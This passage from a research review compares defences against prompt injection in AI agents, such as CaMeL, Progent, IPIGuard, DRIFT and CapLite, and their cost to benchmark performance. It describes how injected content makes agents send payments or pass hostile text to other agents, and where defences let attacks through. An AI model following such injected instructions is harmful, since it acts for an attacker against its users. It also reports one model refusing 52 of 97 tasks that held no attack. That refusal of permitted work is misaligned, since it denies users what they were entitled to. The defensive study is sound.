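To measure the effect of fixing the plan, an experimenter would have to keep GPT-5 as the planner, with the same screen reader, tools and number of attempts, but let it see the screen and revise its plan. Foerster and colleagues did not report such a test. Several other results approximate it in different ways.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 on OSWorld in the Agent S3 harness, with access to the screen. It solved 57.6% of tasks per run and about 78% at least once in ten runs. CaMeL-NOVA, in which GPT-5 planned without seeing the screen and UI-TARS read it, scored 22.0% in one attempt. Isolation may account for only part of the 36-point gap in single-run scores, because the harnesses differ and Claude's two baselines show that a longer step limit can add 20 points. Still, the comparison suggests that the combined system performs far below what its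 planner can do when it sees the screen.

In another experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had each small agent write its own high-level plan once, after seeing the screen, and reuse it in every run. They also turned off random sampling, so the fair comparison is with runs that had neither random sampling nor a fixed plan.

| Agent | Ordinary runs | No random sampling | No random sampling, fixed plan |
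|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 31.3% |

The fixed plan lowered UI-TARS's score by 2.6 points, raised Qwen's by 2 points and made almost no difference to OpenCUA's. This was a much looser constraint than CaMeL's, because the plan was only text in the agent's prompt and the agent still chose every click. But if small agents failed mainly because they kept changing their strategy, even a loose plan should have produced a clearer gain.

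Foerster and colleagues also tested the opposite combination, in which the planner can't see the screen but doesn't have to fix the whole plan in advance. They adapted Fides, a related defence in which the planner chooses one step at a time while the contents of its variables stay hidden, except that their version lets the planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen. On UI-TARS's 60 tasks, it solved 20 in one attempt and 40 in five, against 25 and 39 for CaMeL-NOVA. Choosing the steps one by one brought no clear benefit, and it used almost 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL. The loss in performance may therefore come mainly from not seeing the screen rather than from fixing the plan.

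*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It introduces SA-CUA, a system that shows its planner only the parts of a screenshot that its rules identify as trusted, such as menus and toolbars, and masks the rest. On tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark that plants attacks in websites and desktop applications, Qwen3.8-27B completed 86.2% of tasks in SA-CUA and 18.5% in the computer-use version of CaMeL. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA.

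Besides the masked screenshot, the two systems differ in that SA-CUA can approve a piece of untrusted information after checking it. Suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that has not seen the post works out the answer from trusted sources, and ordinary code accepts the name only if it matches. A planner that must commit in advance can't safely use such a name without asking the user. The tasks in this comparison rely on untrusted content more than many in OSWorld do, which probably makes CaMeL look worse. Still, the 18.5% came from a model of modest size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning blind suits weaker models.

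### Will better planners remove the cost?

Foerster and colleagues expect CaMeL-NOVA to perform better as models improve, without any change to its design. They argue that its success depends mostly on the planner's reasoning and knowledge of common applications, both of which should improve. They add that the planner writes each plan without feedback from earlier ones, so cheaper models would let a developer generate many plans at once, or merge them into one large program with more alternatives.

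Planning quality matters. Foerster and colleagues found that early plans often failed because they made unchecked assumptions about the state of the computer, and that better planning instructions improved performance significantly. With the new instructions, the average program grew from 72 lines and 11 branches to 213 lines and 40 branches. But they developed those instructions by studying which plans succeeded on their benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

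They also compared nine planners on 17 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, with UI-TARS reading the screen each time.

| Planner | Solved in one attempt | Solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok-4 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 1 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |

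GPT-5 did best because its plans varied. It solved only 3 tasks in one attempt, fewer than several other models, but kept solving new ones in later attempts. The two Gemini models and Claude tended to write much the same plan each time, so they gained little from trying again. The newer GPT-5.1 solved half as many tasks as GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro only tied with its predecessor. Foerster and colleagues had tuned the instructions using GPT-5, which may have favoured it. With 17 tasks, each score also has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. The results support the claim that the choice of planner matters, but they are poor evidence that general progress in AI will fix the problem.

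Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a better test, because they ran the same five models with and without CaMeL. In their setup, an orchestrator agent passes parts of the job to specialist agents, and each agent has its own CaMeL planner. They used two benchmarks, AssetOpsBench, which consists of questions about industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tasks among several agents. Both give the agents structured tools, so no model has to read a screen.

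| Model | AssetOpsBench score without → with CaMeL | Share retained | MultiAgentDojo score without → with CaMeL | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 → 20.5 | 32% | 27.8 → 13.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 55.4 | 73% | 76.3 → 42.3 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 64.3 | 79% | 78.4 → 38.1 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 82.1 | 94% | 86.6 → 73.2 | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.0 | 76% | 91.1 → 84.4 | 93% |

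Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks even though none contained an attack, and its scores there cover only the other 45. With the refusals included, its score fell from 69.1% to 53.6%.

Every model lost performance, and the weakest one kept the smallest share of its performance on both benchmarks. This is the reverse of the pattern that Foerster and colleagues reported, and the obvious difference is that each model now had to write its own plans. The result resembles what the formula predicts for a constraint that mainly adds work. On MultiAgentDojo, even the loss in points follows the predicted shape. The weakest model lost 14 points, the middle two lost 34 and 40, and the strongest lost 13 and 7. A later section covers whether still smaller models can write CaMeL's programs at all.

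These results fit the forecast that better planners will lose less, but the trend is uneven, since Fable 5 lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench while GPT-5.5 lost 5. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes only a tool's output showed that an extra step was needed. In other cases, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the change. A better planner can write checks for more of these situations, but only for those it anticipates.

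More attempts have not removed the problem so far. When Foerster and colleagues allowed twenty attempts with Claude reading the screen, CaMeL-NOVA solved about 73% of the tasks, while an unconstrained agent solved all of them with one attempt.

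## Can small models operate defences designed for large ones?

Small models mostly can't operate these defences if they also have to write the plan or policy that the defence enforces. In the computer-use experiments, GPT-5 did that work for the small model. In their November 2026 study, Xu and colleagues instead gave each of 15 open models, with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters, every role in four published defences (CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT) and ran them on AgentDojo. Average benign utility fell under all four, but several of the weaker models scored a little higher with a defence than without one, so the study is directly relevant to whether safety constraints help weaker models.

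### What the model has to write

CaMeL's planner writes the whole job as a Python program. The other three defences ask for something shorter.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the model writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. For example, a rule might allow send_money only when the recipient is the plumber's saved account. The model can revise the rules after each tool result, and ordinary code blocks any call that the current rules don't allow.

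*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model draw up a graph of every tool call the task will need, with blanks for arguments that depend on earlier results. The agent fills in the blanks as it goes and may add calls that only read data, but it can't add one that sends or changes anything.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the task, plus a checklist of what each argument should contain. If the agent departs from the sequence, the harness allows read-only calls, and a model decides whether any other call fits the user's request.

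All three groups worked mainly with commercial models and reported small losses or none. An and colleagues measured 67.0% benign utility for GPT-4o-mini with IPIGuard and 68.0% without it, though they warned that the method needs a model that plans reasonably well. Xu and colleagues' averages for 15 models, shown in the table, are very different. The table includes CapLite, their own alternative, which this section explains later.

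| Defence | What the model writes | Benign utility | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A sequence and a checklist | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CapLite | A plan, but no rules | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |
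| CaMeL | A Python program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |

### Faulty rules and faulty programs

When a model writes the rules, its mistakes can let attacks through. At least one attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, on 13 with IPIGuard and on 11 with DRIFT. The rules were also often too strict. During attacked runs, Progent blocked between 25% and 77% of the calls that would have sent or changed something, depending on the model. Some of those calls served the attacker and should have been blocked, but benign utility also fell by almost 16 points, which suggests that the rules stopped many legitimate calls too.

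A faulty CaMeL program usually makes the task fail rather than letting an attack succeed. The interpreter applies the same security policies to whatever program the model writes, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks were on a single model, LFM2.5-2.6B. But for 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a runnable program. For Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%, because the model returned no code. The harness gives the model up to ten chances to repair its program, which accounts for much of CaMeL's token use. On one Slack task, Qwen3-1.7B used 30 model calls without running a single tool.

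Some failures may have more to do with formats than with ability. DRIFT's original code deletes the first and last characters of each list of tool calls, assuming they are brackets. Small models often leave the brackets out, and their agents then ran no tools, so Xu and colleagues changed the code. Even then, four models scored below 9% with DRIFT. Two of them had been good agents without it. Granite-4.2-8B fell from 75.3% to 5.2% and LFM2.5-2.6B from 72.2% to 5.2%. The four models account for nearly 60% of the benign utility that the 15 models lost with DRIFT. DRIFT stopped every attack only on these four, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agents doing almost nothing.

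An and colleagues separated writing the plan from carrying it out. The table shows benign utility with IPIGuard for different pairs of models.

| Model carrying out the plan | Qwen2.5-7B writes the plan | GPT-4o writes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 75.3% |

The better planner added about 16 points in every row. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the model that carries out the plan added about 24 points in both columns. A small model therefore struggles at least as much with filling in the blanks and reading the results as with planning. Since planning used only about a fifth of the tokens, An and colleagues recommend paying for a stronger planner.

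### Which models gained

The next table ranks Xu and colleagues' 15 models by their benign utility without a defence. Bold marks every score higher than the undefended one.

| Model | None | Progent | IPIGuard | DRIFT | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5 | 13.4 | **19.6** | 12.4 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 11.3 | **21.6** | 18.6 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0 | 26.8 | **38.1** | **37.1** | 19.6 | 22.7 |
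| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1 | 21.6 | 23.7 | 8.2 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 | **53.6** | 23.7 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5 | 35.1 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 33.0 | 24.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 52.6 | 43.3 | **56.7** | 25.8 | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 61.9 | 41.2 | 46.4 | 30.9 | 17.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 29.9 | 36.1 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 72.2 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 5.2 | 16.5 | 21.6 |
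| Granite-4.2-8B | 75.3 | 43.3 | 37.1 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 24.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.7 | 76.3 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 73.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |

In Xu and colleagues' table, seven models scored below 53% without a defence, and five of them scored higher with at least one. The other eight scored above 60% without a defence, and none of them scored higher with any defence. This pattern was found in the results afterwards, and Xu and colleagues did not set out to test it.

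Whether a defence helps a model tracks the model's ability rather than its size. Among the three Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, the weakest, Qwen3-4B, rose from 33.0% to 38.1% with its best defence. The other two fell from 61.9% to 46.4% and from 90.7% to 76.3% with theirs. LFM2.5-2.6B is smaller than all three, but it scored 72.2% without a defence and no more than 22% with any of them.

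The five models' best gains are small, at one, two, four, five and six extra tasks out of 97. Qwen3-8B's gain of six with DRIFT could, for example, come from 13 tasks changing for the better and 7 for the worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration once, with random sampling off, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty about how a model would do on other tasks. An and colleagues also had sampling off, yet they report both 67.0% and 69.1% for what appears to be the same combination of GPT-4o-mini and IPIGuard.

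Picking the best of five defences after seeing the results also makes the weak models look better than they are. Only 6 of the 35 combinations of the seven weak models and five defences raised the score. No defence raised the group's average, which was 37.0% without a defence and 33.0% with IPIGuard, the defence that lowered it least.

The clustering of the gains is harder to dismiss. If five gains had landed at random among the 15 models, all five would have fallen within the bottom seven less than 1% of the time. But random changes are more likely to produce gains in weaker models, which have more unsolved tasks. A model that solves 94% of the tasks has six left to gain and 91 to lose, while a model that solves 20% has many more to gain than to lose. Three of the five models that gained also belong to the same Qwen3 generation, so they are not independent cases.

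If the gains are real, they probably don't come from blocking bad actions. None of the 15 models gained with Progent, which does little except block actions. All six gains came with IPIGuard or DRIFT, which make the model plan its tool calls before it acts. IPIGuard also prompts the agent after each result to look for missing steps, and tells it to open any links, documents or unread e-mails it finds. The harness could give a weak agent this useful advice without restricting anything. Xu and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the compulsory plan may have replaced some of that reasoning.

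An and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini support this. When they held the agent strictly to its graph, with no extra read-only calls, benign utility was about 52%. Allowing those calls raised it to between 65% and 69%, roughly the undefended score, so the restriction itself had reduced utility.

The pattern is less consistent under attack. Qwen3-8B completed 36.1% of attacked tasks undefended and 51.0% with DRIFT, a much larger gain than it had without attacks. Two of the stronger models also improved. Gemma-4-12B went from 63.4% to 67.5% with IPIGuard, and Qwen3-32B from 50.7% to 52.7%. A defence that stops an agent from following injected instructions leaves it free to finish the user's task, which can help a model of any strength.

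All of these figures come from AgentDojo, so Wang and colleagues' objection to such benchmarks applies here too. The strict defences would probably lose more on tasks that depend on what the agent reads.

### Letting ordinary code write the rules

Xu and colleagues concluded that a small model should not write its own security rules, so they built CapLite, which uses ordinary code to derive the rules from the tools' names, descriptions and argument lists. A tool counts as read-only if its name and description both start with verbs such as "get" or "search", and as a write if either starts with a verb such as "send", "create" or "pay". CapLite refuses to run any tool it can't classify. For each write, the code also identifies the arguments that decide whom or what the call affects, such as recipients, amounts and file identifiers.

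The model still makes the plan, seeing only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It lists at most ten calls, and the writes on that list are final. The agent can then look things up with read-only calls, and it fills each blank by choosing from values that code has extracted from the results. Before a write runs, code checks that every recipient, amount or other sensitive argument appears exactly in the user's request. An injection can still affect a date, the text of a message or the final answer, but it can't add a payment or redirect one to an account the user did not name. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs.

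With the plumber's bill, for example, CapLite would have to stop and ask the owner to confirm 140 euros, because the owner asked the agent to pay the bill that came today but didn't state the amount. Nobody answered such questions in the experiments, and Xu and colleagues counted those runs as failures.

However, unanswered questions caused only 8% of the failures in runs without attacks. In 43% of these failures, the plan contained the wrong writes or was missing one, and most of those plans contained no writes at all. In another 38%, the run finished with the wrong outcome, usually because the agent answered a question incorrectly. With CapLite, the model doesn't have to write rules, but it still has to plan before it has seen any data.

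When Xu and colleagues removed the security check on eight of the models, average benign utility rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The same models averaged 47.2% with no defence, so the check accounts for about a quarter of the utility lost under the defence. In a separate test, letting the planner add writes after reading the results recovered 2.1 points and let 53 attacks through. The remaining loss probably comes from the extra work CapLite creates by dividing the task among several narrow model calls, since a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

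No model gained under CapLite, and the strong ones lost a lot, with Qwen3.5-9B falling from 93.8% to 27.8%. Whether CapLite or CaMeL lowers a model's score less depends on how well the model writes code. Gemma-4-12B failed to produce a runnable CaMeL program in only 3% of runs and scored 53.6% with CaMeL, against 41.2% with CapLite. CapLite's plans can't loop over a list of records or branch on what the records contain. Granite-4.2-8B, which usually returned no program, scored 9.3% with CaMeL and 27.8% with CapLite.

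### Checking each action instead of planning ahead

In *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses each tool call as it normally would, without having to supply a plan, and the harness inspects the call before running it. A model reads the record so far and identifies what led to the call and to each of its arguments. Code turns these links into a graph, labels every item by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and carries the labels along the links. If a stranger's e-mail prompted a transfer, the transfer inherits the e-mail's low trust label and the harness stops the run.

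Agents completed 72% of AgentDojo's tasks with AgentArmor, compared with 73% undefended, 64% with Progent and 48% with CaMeL. AgentArmor reduced attack success from 41% to 3%. Its security guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because it depends on a model correctly identifying the cause of each action. But its small loss in utility suggests that much of the utility lost with the other defences comes from making the model commit to something in advance.

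Progent and CaMeL also lost fewer points in this comparison than in Xu and colleagues' study. Progent lost 9 instead of almost 16, and CaMeL lost 25 instead of more than 34. The agents in the AgentArmor experiments ran on commercial models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so this is some evidence that these defences suit larger models better, although the two studies used different versions of the benchmark.

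AgentArmor's results for individual models are weaker evidence on that question. With the defence running and no attacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 87.0% of tasks, GPT-4o-mini 76.3%, GPT-4o 71.8%, Llama-3.3-70B 58.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 41.7%. The AgentArmor team infer that stronger models work better with their defence. But a weaker model would probably rank lower without it too, and GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o.

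### CaMeL with several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a stricter constraint than CaMeL on models with a wider range of ability. When each agent in a team has its own CaMeL planner, as in the results described earlier, some attacks can still succeed. The orchestrator never reads the stranger's e-mail, but its program can paste the e-mail's text into the instructions it sends to another agent, whose planner then treats that text as a trusted request. In this way, 0.5% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

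Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and named variables, whose contents the receiving planner never sees. No attack succeeded against it. The planners have more to do, because each must write a program that handles these unseen contents. The table shows benign utility on MultiAgentDojo, excluding the tasks that Claude Fable 5 refused.

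| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The extra restriction reduced Flash-Lite's remaining score by almost half but did not lower Fable 5's. The effect was less consistent on AssetOpsBench, where Flash-Lite rose from 20.5% to 26.8%, a change within the margin of error, while GPT-4.1 fell from 64.3% to 48.2%.

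Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's general ability and how often its programs, rules or graphs failed. The strongest correlation was 0.33. With only 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate trend. They did see a trend within the Gemma 4 family, where the share of runs without a runnable CaMeL program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that such a trend becomes clear when frontier models are included.

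CaMeL also needs advance descriptions of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest burden because a developer writes them once for each set of tools, but the planner still has to use them correctly. IPIGuard's agent fills in the blanks after reading the results, so it doesn't need to know their format beforehand. This may be one reason Xu and colleagues' seven weakest models averaged 33.0% with IPIGuard and 21.1% with CaMeL.

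## Does forcing an output format make a model reason worse?

Making a model reason in a fixed format often makes it reason worse, and this has usually hurt weak models more than strong ones. A format imposed only on the final answer does not make reasoning worse, as long as the model can reason freely first and the format allows the right answer.

The question matters for small models because many of them failed in Xu and colleagues' tests by writing a plan or program that the harness couldn't use. Constrained decoding can prevent malformed output, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it also makes the content worse.

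### How a mask changes an answer

Suppose a quarantined model has to read the plumber's bill and return the amount due, 140 euros, as `{"amount": 140}`. This is JSON, a notation that stores data in named fields so other programs can read it. The table gives invented probabilities for the two points where the model might go wrong. At every other point, it writes the right token with certainty.

| Point in the answer | Without the mask | With the mask |
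|---|---|---|
| First token | Opening brace 0.9, "The" 0.1 | Opening brace 1 |
| Value of the amount | 140: 0.4, 180: 0.4, quotation mark: 0.2 | 140: 0.5, 180: 0.5 |

Without the mask, the model gives the right answer, 140, in the right format with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. It returns the wrong answer, 180, equally often, and the harness can't parse the remaining 28% of its outputs. With the mask, 140 and 180 each have a probability of 0.50. The mask makes every output parseable, but the model is no better at telling 140 from 180. If the harness were also given the rule that the plumber never charges more than 150 euros, it could block 180, and the model would always be right.

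### The dispute over format and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by testing five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, with formats of varying strictness. Scores on reasoning tasks usually fell as the format became stricter. They were mostly lowest in JSON mode, a provider setting for producing valid JSON. When a model answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to JSON, its scores barely fell.

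In one of the tasks, Last Letter, the model has to join the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reason field every time, so it answered before it had worked anything out. Its low score may have had more to do with the order of the fields than with JSON.

JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification tasks. With it, Gemini 1.5 Flash was much more accurate at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced selection mistakes, which is the *errors removed* effect.

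Writing for .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software, Kurt argued in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not comparable. The free-text prompt for Last Letter described the expected response, but the JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the task on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the required fields and a worked example. Accuracy was 73% without a mask and 77% with one. On the other two disputed tasks, structured answers scored one and three points higher than unstructured ones.

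These gains are small (four points on Last Letter's 150 questions is six questions), and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. But they show that the large losses were avoidable. Kurt also found that the scoring method could matter more than the format. The same free-text answers from Llama scored 35% when a strict text pattern extracted the final answers, 57% when a second language model extracted them, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

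Tam and colleagues' own results for GPT-4o-mini also suggest that stricter formats are not always worse. The model scored higher on all three reasoning tasks when the provider enforced an exact set of fields than in the looser JSON mode. On Last Letter, it scored 86.1% with the exact fields, 83.1% in free text and 76.0% in JSON mode.

But some formats limit what a model can work out. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models with a fixed number of layers. Such a model gets one round of computation for each token it writes, so a format that allows only "yes" or "no" gives it a single round. Complexity theorists believe one round is too little for some problems, such as the route-finding problem that Gai and colleagues used. A model can solve that problem if it can write down intermediate steps.

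Banerjee and colleagues also proved that the limit disappears if the format allows free reasoning before the answer. Their method, CRANE, switches the mask off while the model reasons and on when it writes a formal expression. It scored up to 10 percentage points higher than the usual masked and unmasked methods on symbolic mathematics and logic problems.

The theorem applies to frontier models too, but it concerns problems that can grow without limit. A larger model may solve bigger cases in one round, so we can't use the theorem to predict which models will lose more on a given benchmark.

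In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could reason in text. When the software forced it to submit each answer through a function call, it usually wrote only the call, without reasoning first, and solved 10%.

### Why masking only the answer cannot hurt

A proof published in October 2026 explains when a mask is safe. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compare a model with and without a mask while keeping the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format the same. They show that:

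probability of the correct answer with the mask = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the correct answer. Each Z is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens at that step, given that it has written the correct answer up to that point. In the plumber example, the totals are 0.9 and 0.8 at the two uncertain steps and 1 everywhere else, so the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.50.

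Each total is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability. It raises the probability whenever the mask blocks a token that the model might have written instead of the next correct one. The conclusion also holds without random sampling. If the correct token was the model's first choice at every step, it still is after the mask removes some of the alternatives.

Even so, masking isn't always the best way to get a valid answer, because it can distort the relative probabilities of valid answers. Suppose that, without a mask, the model starts with 140 or 180 equally often. After 140 it always closes the JSON correctly, but after 180 it adds the forbidden word "euros" nine times out of ten. With a mask, each amount keeps its probability of 0.5. If the harness instead rejected invalid outputs and asked again, 140 would make up 0.5 / 0.55 = 91% of the accepted answers. *The Format Tax*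 (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes several methods that try to correct this distortion but need more computation.

The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer. If it doesn't, the probability of a correct answer drops to zero. A developer can cause this by accident. For example, many models put JSON inside a code block, which starts with three backticks, and a mask that requires an opening brace first rules out the code block. A developer who would accept a code block has to write a format that allows it.

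Nguyen and colleagues also tested a milder version of this problem, in which the model could still express the right answer but not in its usual words. They asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. The weakest model lost the fewest points, but the difference is slight because all four kept between 90% and 93% of their accuracy.

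The proof also assumes that the mask does not restrict the reasoning. A mask that did could block good arguments as well as bad ones, so it could improve or worsen the model's answers. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", scores on competition mathematics rose by between 1 and 2.5 points for three models and fell by 6.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

### Do weaker models gain more from a mask?

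Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. In some tests, an eleventh open model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer from another model's free reasoning. On Last Letter, masking this extraction step added 5.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.0 for Qwen3-8B, 5.8 for Qwen3.5-2B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B.

The mask was on Qwen3-32B in every case, and the smaller models only supplied the reasoning, so these numbers don't measure how a mask affects models of different sizes. The gain appears to shrink with model size, but the differences may reflect how clearly each model stated its answer. Scores also varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for Qwen3-8B. Both conditions used the same reasoning, so the gains are more certain than this spread suggests, but a difference of two or three points between two models' gains is weak evidence of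 a trend.

Other tests in the same study applied a mask to the model that solved the problem. They used a method from *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) that lets the model reason freely until it writes a particular token, then switches the mask on. The mask enforced both the JSON format and the correct number of letters. The table shows accuracy on Last Letter and on a harder version with eight names, and the share of each model's errors that the mask removed.

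| Model | Four names, without → with mask | Errors removed | Eight names, without → with mask | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.2 → 65.2 | 24% | 13.5 → 23.8 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 → 59.6 | 10% | 22.4 → 33.4 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 76.4 | 16% | 38.7 → 47.3 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 → 75.5 | 51% | 18.1 → 38.4 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.3 → 88.8 | 33% | 61.0 → 64.8 | 10% |
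| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 → 92.8 | 42% | 65.7 → 70.5 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 → 95.7 | 30% | 79.5 → 83.9 | 21% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.6 → 63.4 | 21% | 14.4 → 16.5 | 2% |
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 → 71.0 | 38% | 15.5 → 28.7 | 16% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 → 56.6 | 25% | 14.0 → 23.9 | 12% |

Weaker models tend to gain more points. In the Qwen3.5 family, the gain on four names falls from 25.4 points for the smallest model to 1.8 for the largest. This is at least partly because stronger models have fewer errors to remove, and the largest already scores 93.9%. On eight names, the mask removed a similar share of errors for the smallest model (25%) and the largest (21%), and a lower share for the two in between.

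All ten models improved, including the strongest. These results support part of the claim that constraints help weaker models, but they give no sign that a mask on the answer holds strong models back. None of the ten was a frontier model.

The mask also specified the number of letters in the answer, which the models sometimes ignored. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya", and the mask made it write a fourth letter. In another, the mask removed the spaces from "H E N E", which the scoring had counted as wrong. Enforcing JSON alone added at most 1.2 points for every model except Qwen3.5-2B, which often failed to produce the required ending. Most of the benefit therefore came from ruling out specific wrong answers, as in the example of the plumber who never charges more than 150 euros.

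### What happens when the mask covers the reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues also had the models reason inside a JSON field, with the mask on from the first token. The weakest models did much worse this way than when they reasoned freely before the masked answer. On four names, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 65.2% to 9.8% and Llama3-8B from 71.0% to 2.0%. Qwen3.5-27B lost only 2.4 points, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better in JSON. This reverses the pattern Foerster and colleagues reported. It resembles the *work added* effect, since the model has to solve the problem and maintain a format at the same time.

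Nguyen and colleagues blame the instruction to use JSON rather than the mask, because these models scored even lower when they received the same instruction without a mask. But they counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. A common failure was reasoning in prose before giving the JSON, which a more lenient grader would have accepted. On four names, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 192 tokens without the mask and 73 with it, so the mask may well have cut useful reasoning short for this model.

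Lee and colleagues used more lenient scoring, which gave credit for a correct answer even in the wrong format, so a mask could not gain points just by making the output readable. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer. The average drop from the mask did not clearly depend on model size. It was 2.2 points for Qwen3-32B and 2.1 for Qwen3-8B, but 1.4 for OLMo 3.1 32B and 3.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

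Recent commercial models mostly avoided the loss. With JSON enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.6 points higher than in free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 4.3 points higher. GPT-5.4-nano also did slightly better with enforced JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the provider's software enforced XML, another notation for structured data. Lee and colleagues treat that drop as a fault specific to the model. Letting the open models reason before they wrote the formatted answer recovered most of their lost accuracy.

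### When the mask blocks a tool call

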